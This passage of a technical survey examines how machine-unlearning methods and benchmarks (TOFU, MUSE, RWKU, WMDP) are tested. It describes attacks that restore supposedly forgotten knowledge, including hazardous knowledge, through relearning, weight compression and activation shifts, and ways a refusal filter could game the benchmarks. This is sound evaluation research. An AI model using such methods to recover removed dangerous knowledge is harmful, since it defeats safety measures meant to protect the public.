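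Two unrelated splits would not work either. If some records are in the forget set in both splits and others are in the test set in both, an attacker with a list of these records can ignore the model, wait until the source produces one of them, and win every time, which gives it an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

### What the quality scores show

Tu and colleagues tested eight procedures on CIFAR-10 with four existing attacks, using a tenth of the training data as the forget set. The table gives two scores for models trained without privacy noise. One is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten example above a random test example, so 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

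| Procedure | Unlearning quality | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.574 | 0.753 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.576 | 0.752 |
| Negative gradient | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.675 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 | 0.756 |
| Full retraining | 0.993 | 0.512 |

A model that has unlearned nothing scores 0.587, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that a method has done more than half of the unlearning. Tu and colleagues attribute the high baseline score partly to weak attacks. Two methods score slightly below this baseline, although the differences are close to the measurement error.

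The two columns differ most for selective synaptic dampening, which has the best quality of the approximate methods but the worst AUC. An AUC of 0.756 implies that some cut-off has an advantage of at least 0.30. If both columns were computed from the same attack scores, a better cut-off would have reduced the quality from 0.888 to about 0.70 or less. The definition assumes the strongest efficient attacker, and a fixed set of attacks can be much weaker.

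### Does the theorem explain the results?

Tu and colleagues prove that if a method satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal, every attacker's advantage is at most

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

An advantage can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if it is below 1. With δ = 0, this requires ε below ln 3, or about 1.1.

Their main experiment used ε = 50, 150 and 600. They trained the models with differential privacy so that leaving them unchanged would count as certified removal. The quality of the unchanged model fell from 0.972 to 0.960 and then 0.932 as ε rose, and they present this trend as support for the theorem. But the theorem's bound is 2 at these values of ε, which allows any result. The stated ε also covers only one record, while the forget set had more than a thousand, so group privacy makes the relevant ε tens of thousands or more. The trend also fits a simpler explanation,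 which is that models learn more from every image as ε rises and the noise decreases. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.1% over the same range.

A smaller experiment did use values for which the bound has content. It applied the certified method of Guo and colleagues to a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s:

| ε | Measured advantage | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
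| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.76 |

The adversary's measured advantage against retraining was 0.002. The results are consistent with the theorem, but they are so far below its bound that they would also be consistent with a much weaker theorem.

Swapping the forget and test sets also gives a tighter bound. Take a set of examples that the model has forgotten in one split and never seen in the other. The unlearned models from both splits must be within a factor e^ε of the same retrained model. If δ = 0, the probabilities that the attacker answers "test" can then differ by at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is below 1 for every ε. A quality of Q therefore implies that ε is at least −ln Q. For the model with no unlearning, this lower bound is only 0.53, so the test could not refute a claim of ε = 0.6 by an operator who did no unlearning.

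### Three classes and two models

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* changes both the question and what the attacker sees. The challenger picks an example from the forget set, the retain set or unseen data, each with probability one third. The attacker can query the original model as well as the unlearned one, though it sees only their outputs. (The paper says that Hayes and colleagues also use both models, but in their game the attacker receives only the unlearned one.)

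The paper's attack identifies examples in the forget set by training a single classifier on features computed from the outputs of the models before and after unlearning. An ordinary membership test on each model can also flag examples that change from member to non-member, but this works poorly because the two tests make independent errors. Their combined results may even imply that an example joined the training data during unlearning.

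The attack classified 95.6% of examples correctly on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, when the operator used SISA, which is exact for requests chosen in advance. The attack therefore doesn't refute the claim that the unlearned model has the same distribution as a retrained model. It is a statistical version of the differencing attack on the published sum.

The paper also reports that retained examples become easier to recognise. After full retraining, an older attack identified 90.9% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members, up from 80.3% before the deletion. The attack may also have labelled more unseen images as members, so this rise alone does not show that it improved. The paper's combined attack is stronger evidence, because it recognised retained examples more accurately than an attack on either model alone, by up to 22.7%. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also finds that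 access to both models exposes retained data.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes that operators take the old model offline. This is a weak safeguard against attacks that use only outputs, because an attacker who saved the old model's answers about a few people of interest no longer needs access to it.

### Which definitions the tests can refute

| Test | What the attacker compares | Definition a successful attack can refute |
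|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA on images; forget-or-test game | Forgotten and unseen examples, using unlearned models | Closeness to some reference that does not use the deleted data, and therefore certified removal |
| Competition score; RULI's comparison with retraining | Unlearned and retrained models, using forgotten examples | Certified removal |
| Three-class game | Outputs before and after deletion | Weak deletion-compliance, as Gao and colleagues define it |

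An operator who answers every request with the same untrained model gets a perfect quality score in the forget-or-test game, because that model treats forgotten and test examples alike. The game therefore fits Chourasia and Shah's definition, which accepts any reference that does not use the deleted record. The untrained model would fail the competition's comparison with retraining. High unlearning quality is necessary for certified removal with a small ε, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

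If the attacker in the three-class game can tell forgotten examples from retained ones, the service reveals which records it deleted, which weak deletion-compliance forbids. Better recognition of retained examples also suggests a breach of undeleted-data safety, but to prove one, a tester would have to show that nobody could have learned as much from the first release and the deleted records.

All of these attacks use only the model's outputs, so they would miss information that an operator left only in the parameters. They also test examples one at a time. Tu and colleagues define their game for attackers who can draw many examples, but they knew of no existing attack that combines results across examples. They argue that such an attack would be realistic because a developer who collects images from the web will usually take all the images on a page or none. If an attack is right 52% of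 the time on each image and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 images from the same source is right about 90% of the time.

Most forget sets in these experiments are random, though RULI targets vulnerable examples. No requester reacts to a model that the operator has released, so the results provide no evidence about adaptive requests. The attacker also sees only a model, so the results do not cover the files, logs and indexes that deletion-compliance and deletion-as-control include.

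## What language-model unlearning benchmarks test

Most unlearning benchmarks for language models, unlike membership inference tests, check whether the model can still answer questions about the material it should have forgotten. Of the four widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE include a reference model trained without the forget set, while RWKU and WMDP have none and count wrong answers as success.

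### TOFU's truth ratio

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors so that they would know exactly where a model had learned each fact. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. An unlearning method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining (fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors) as a solution.

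The main score, forget quality, depends on whether the model prefers true answers to false ones. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and a false version says romance. For each question q, the truth ratio is

R = [average of P(false answer | q)^(1/length) over five false answers] / P(reworded true answer | q)^(1/length),

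where length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent prevents long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The true answer is a reworded one because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. If the model gives the true answer 0.6 and the false ones 0.12 on average, R is 0.2, so it probably knows the genre. A model that never saw the author might give 0.30 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.1.

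The tester computes R for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned and the retrained model, then compares the two lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two lists that fall below it. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8 but only 50% of the retrained model's are, D is at least 0.2. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a D at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author forget set.

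None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the two-author set. Some did on larger sets, but the resulting models were unusable.

This score corresponds to an attacker who can read the probabilities a model gives to chosen answers but has neither its parameters nor the original model. It is most similar to the formal definition that requires the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models to be close.

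### Why a high p-value does not establish indistinguishability

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the difference between the models, so the test is easier to pass when the tester asks fewer questions. With two forgotten authors and 40 questions, a D of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same D gives about 0.0000002. A method tested on only 40 questions can pass with a D as large as 0.3. These figures treat the questions as independent.

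The test also ignores which question produced which ratio. Suppose the retrained model has a ratio of 0.4 for a question about one author and 1.2 for a question about another, while the unlearned model has 1.2 and 0.4. Both lists contain the same values, so D is zero, even though the unlearned model strongly favors the true answer to the second question and the retrained model does not.

Maini and colleagues report a high p-value for two models that are easy to tell apart. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the same 180 authors, compared the models' truth ratios on questions about those authors, and got a p-value of 0.90. Yet after fine-tuning on all the authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and Phi-1.5 scored 0.87.

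*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set. Its method adjusts the original model's predictions using a second model. Yoon and colleagues point out that methods of this type leave the original weights unchanged. An attacker who obtained the whole system could therefore query the original model directly.

TOFU also compares only one unlearned model with one retrained model, whereas an (ε, δ) bound applies to the distributions over both kinds of model. A very low p-value is still good evidence that the two models differ.

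### MUSE: six criteria, three of them about forgetting

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text. The forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles in one test and 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter books in the other. The researchers started with seven-billion-parameter models that had not been trained on this text and fine-tuned them on the forget and retain sets together. To make the retrained model for each test, they fine-tuned the same starting model on the retain set alone.

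Three of the scores measure forgetting:

- VerbMem gives the model the opening of a forgotten passage and measures the overlap between its continuation and the real one.
- KnowMem measures the overlap between its answers and the correct answers to questions about the text.
- PrivLeak runs a membership inference attack and calculates (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model. A result between −5% and 5% is a pass.

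In the attack used here, an AUC near 0 means the forgotten text still looks like training data, and an AUC near 1 means it looks less familiar than unseen text. The other criteria cover the model's usefulness, large forget sets and repeated requests. The table shows some of the results for news articles. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | KnowMem on retain set |
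|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it was never trained on, but MUSE counts any lower score as success. Gradient ascent gets two perfect scores of zero because it destroyed the model, which can no longer answer questions about the retain set either. Gradient ascent also comes closest to passing the privacy test, since a broken model behaves almost the same on forgotten and unseen articles.

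A model unlearned with NPO almost never continues an article it was meant to forget word for word, but it answers questions about those articles much better than the retrained model does, so quotation and knowledge need separate scores.

PrivLeak is the score closest to a formal definition, but it is an average over the forget set. Suppose unlearning gives half of the forgotten articles membership-inference scores far above those of any unseen article, and the other half scores far below. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, the unlearned model does too, and PrivLeak is zero. An attacker could still identify every forgotten article by looking for extremely high or low scores.

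MUSE also tests four deletion requests in a row. It measures how useful the model remains after each request, but not what an attacker could learn by comparing the successive releases.

### RWKU: forgetting a famous person

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a developer can make a model forget one of 200 famous people. The developer receives only the model and the person's name, with no forget set or retain set. Jin, Cao and colleagues chose this design because the facts about a famous person come from too many documents to list.

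The benchmark has 13,131 test questions. Some are Wikipedia sentences with a blank to fill in, others are direct questions, and 6,984 are adversarial versions that, for example, reword the question, translate it or add background about the person. Jin and colleagues kept only facts that Llama-3-8B could already recall. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and lower is better. Another 11,379 questions test related knowledge the model should keep. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

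In RWKU, the attacker can only send text and read replies, except in a separate set of membership tests that use the model's loss. The closest formal definition bounds the probability that the model reveals a fact, but it covers all possible prompts, whereas RWKU averages over a fixed list. Without a retrained model, nobody knows what score a model would get if it had never learned the facts.

### WMDP: forgetting dangerous knowledge

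*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and the researchers removed the most sensitive ones. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25%. The tester takes the option letter the model scores highest as its answer.

Their unlearning method, CUT, fine-tunes the model to change its internal activations on hazardous text while keeping them stable on ordinary text. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Models scored about the same on 122 biology questions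 that they had withheld as too sensitive as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a substitute.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the model through a company's server and sees only its output tokens and their scores. They state that CUT does not prevent relearning in models with public parameters.

A model without hazardous knowledge could score above 25%. Suppose general biology lets it rule out two of the four options in 40% of the questions. It would then score 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%, and an unlearned model at 25% would do worse than one that had never learned the dangerous material. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise correct answers to avoid them consistently.

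*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still treats lower accuracy on WMDP as better forgetting. It uses the benchmark's collection of papers and documents as the forget set, though a model may have learned the same facts from other sources.

### A model that only refuses

A developer could leave the original model unchanged and add a filter that replaces any answer about the material to be forgotten with "I don't know". This system would score close to zero on RWKU's questions and on MUSE's VerbMem and KnowMem, which is better than a retrained model could do.

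A filter on the model's written replies would fail the tests that read probabilities from the model behind it. TOFU's p-value would still be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author set, and PrivLeak on the news articles would still be −99.8%. The filter would also fail WMDP, because the tester compares the model's scores for the four answer letters and never reads a written reply. But a model altered to always give the letter A the highest score would get about 25% on WMDP without losing any knowledge.

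Jin and colleagues' results show how well refusal does in practice. They tested Llama-3-8B with an instruction to behave as if it had forgotten the person, and separately fine-tuned it to answer "I do not know the answer":

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
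| Instruction to forget | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |

The instruction achieved the lowest scores on all three kinds of question without changing any parameters. Fine-tuning to refuse worked well on direct questions, but the model still filled in most of the blanks. The fine-tuned model's average loss on text about the person was 222.7, slightly below the original 226.7, so it had not become worse at predicting that text.

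When the reference is a retrained model, refusing to answer is a mistake. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE for TOFU's questions before it was trained on the invented authors, because it guessed plausible answers. If a model guesses about every other unknown author but refuses to discuss Carmen Montenegro, an attacker can tell whose data the developer removed. One of the four methods that fell short of 0.05 on TOFU's two-author set trained the model to say it did not know.

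Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model, and judge success by whether the answer disappears. A result described as "tested on TOFU" may therefore involve no comparison with a retrained model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest classifying methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it, since erasure laws may demand removal while a filter for harmful content may need only suppression. This makes a method's goal clearer, but a method that aims at removal may still achieve only suppression, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge about gradient ascent.

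### Asking in another language

Developers usually unlearn and test in English. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the authors in one language, removed two authors in the same or another language, and asked about them in all five. Word overlap penalizes correct paraphrases, so they used a separate model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. They averaged the scores over five choices of forgotten authors.

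When the model had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English reduced its score on English questions from 93 to 3, but unlearning them in Chinese reduced it only to 86. A model that had learned them in Turkish started at 99 on Turkish questions and still scored 44 after unlearning in English. A developer who tested only the language used for unlearning would miss what the model can still answer in other languages.

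A wrong answer to a translated question is also weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Before any unlearning, the English-trained model scored only 11 on questions asked and answered in German. When instructed to reply in English to the same German questions, it scored 61 points higher, so it had the facts but could not express them well in German.

### Compressed weights

Developers often store parameters at lower precision to save memory. Yoon and colleagues list this among the changes that bring back forgotten content. Rounding can undo the unlearning. Suppose unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. The problem is worst for methods that protect a model's usefulness by changing its parameters very little.

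Compression is a particularly clear test because it uses no training data and so cannot add a deleted fact to the model. If many specific answers return, the information must still have been in the weights. A tester should still compress a retrained model in the same way, in case rounding makes models more likely to produce guesses.

### Reading and changing internal activations

Li and colleagues checked whether their unlearned models still represented the right answers internally. They trained linear classifiers on the models' activations for half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This rules out knowledge that a linear classifier can easily read, but not knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

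Xiang and colleagues changed the activations instead of just reading them. They first measured how unlearning a different group of authors shifted the activations, then reversed that shift while the unlearned model answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. A shift calculated from English questions also brought back answers in the other four languages.

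They calculated the shift without using the forgotten facts, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. The result is therefore strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. It is less useful for estimating what an outsider could do, because calculating the shift required the model from before unlearning, which could simply have answered the questions. They also chose the strength of the intervention using the questions about the forgotten facts, in order to find the largest possible recovery.

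The intervention may also have turned refusals into guesses, some of which would be right. Applying it to a model trained only on the other 198 authors would show how many points come from guessing.

Xiang and colleagues also report that the unlearned model's activations did not return to those of the base model, and take this as a further sign of suppression. This evidence is weaker because the base model is the wrong reference. Fine-tuning on only the other 198 authors would also have moved the activations away from those of the base model.

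### Relearning tests

If the attacker in a relearning test trains the model on the unlearned facts, the model will learn them whether or not unlearning had removed them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore splits the facts into two parts, 80% and 20%, with as little overlap as possible. The developer unlearns both parts, the attacker trains the model on the larger part, and the tester asks only about the smaller one.

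The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of WMDP questions and on Years, a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. RMU is a later version of CUT that pushes activations towards a random direction. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the MLP layers, which appear to store many facts. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make the changes harder to undo. Each cell gives accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning.

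| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for comparison | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Relearning restored about 90% of the cybersecurity accuracy lost after RMU, and about 18% of that lost after the most resistant combination. That combination also did less damage to the model. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU, compared with 64.7% after the combination and 52.8% after RMU.

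The two additions rely on an observation about activations, which vary mostly along a few main directions shared by many examples. Standard unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning quickly reverses the change. Under a simplified model of training, the share recovered along a direction is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If a direction with variance 1 recovers 90% in a given time, one with variance 0.01 recovers only 2.3%. CIR removes the main directions from each training update, and MCU removes them from the unlearning objective, so both concentrate the change in the slower directions. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions in place of the main ones, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 37.6% instead of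 31.6%.

### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge?

Testing on separate facts only partly solves the problem, because training on some cybersecurity facts can help a model work out others. Years is a cleaner test, since the date of one event reveals little about the date of another. The model unlearned with RMU still regained about 88% of its lost accuracy on Years, so new learning is unlikely to explain most of the recovery.

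Distinguishing recovered knowledge from new learning requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose relearning raises an unlearned model's score from 28% to 50%, and the same training raises a retrained model's score from 28% to 35%. New learning could account for about 7 of the 22 points, and the other 15 would be evidence that unlearning did not remove all the knowledge. TOFU and MUSE make this comparison easy because they already include a retrained model. For WMDP, someone would have to train a large model without the hazardous material.

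The control matters most for the methods that do well. If a model that had never learned the material also reached 31% on cybersecurity after the same training, the most resistant combination would have passed almost perfectly. If that model stayed at 25%, the unlearned model would still contain some of the old knowledge.

Forgotten knowledge can return even without an attacker. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget school biology, reducing its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. When they then made it forget chemistry and physics, its biology accuracy rose to 44.7%, although it had not been retrained on biology.

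### Other ways to resist relearning

Wu and colleagues' own method inserts a projection after certain layers to remove the directions associated with the unwanted knowledge. If a layer's activations are (3, 4) and the second direction is unwanted, the projection outputs (3, 0), and later layers cannot reconstruct the 4. In the relearning test, they made the model forget one biology topic and then trained it on two related topics. After five passes over this data, accuracy on the forgotten topic was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best of the other methods.

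Wu and colleagues call the projection irreversible. This is true of the activations but not necessarily of the model, since the method trains only the projection and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If a developer releases the projection and the parameters, anyone can remove the projection. The method is better suited to a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers and can keep the projection in place.

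Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to slow harmful training. Earlier methods, such as Tran and Woo's, increase the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues point out that training can still be fast if the loss is steep near the released parameters, so they also make its gradient small there. A training step of size η reduces the loss by roughly η times the square of the gradient's length, so with a gradient a tenth as long, each step reduces the loss by roughly a hundredth as much. The attacker could take larger steps, but a step size above 2 divided by the greatest curvature may not reduce the loss.

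They report that models treated this way resist relearning better after unlearning. But their theory covers plain gradient descent, and many developers fine-tune with optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter. This rescaling can partly cancel the effect of a small gradient.

### What a pass shows

| Evaluation | Attacker's access | Reference model | Nearest definition | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
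|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget quality | Probabilities of chosen answers | Retrained | Closeness to the retrained model's outputs | The test found no difference in truth ratios with this many questions | That the distributions are close, or that the models agree on each question |
| MUSE VerbMem and KnowMem | Text replies | Retrained, as an upper limit | Bound on revealing a text or fact | The model reveals no more than the retrained one on these prompts | That it behaves like the retrained model, or still works at all |
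| MUSE PrivLeak | Output probabilities | Retrained | Membership inference game | One attack has about the same AUC on both models | Protection against other attacks, or for each individual text |
| RWKU questions | Text replies, including to reworded and translated questions | None | Bound on revealing a fact, averaged over fixed prompts | The model rarely gives these answers | That it lacks the knowledge |
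| WMDP | Scores for four answer letters | None; guessing gets 25% | Bound on revealing a fact, averaged over fixed questions | The model does not pick the right letters | That the knowledge is gone from the weights |
| Compression | Parameters | Ideally retrained | Ignorance, for an attacker with the parameters | Rounding does not restore the answers | Resistance to further training |
| Changing activations | Parameters and, in Xiang and colleagues' test, the model before unlearning | Ideally retrained | Ignorance, for an attacker with the parameters | The shifts tried do not restore the answers | That no other change would |
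| Relearning on separate facts | Parameters and related data | Ideally one that never had the knowledge | Relearning cost at least that of the reference | The training tried restores little | Resistance to other data, optimisers or longer training |
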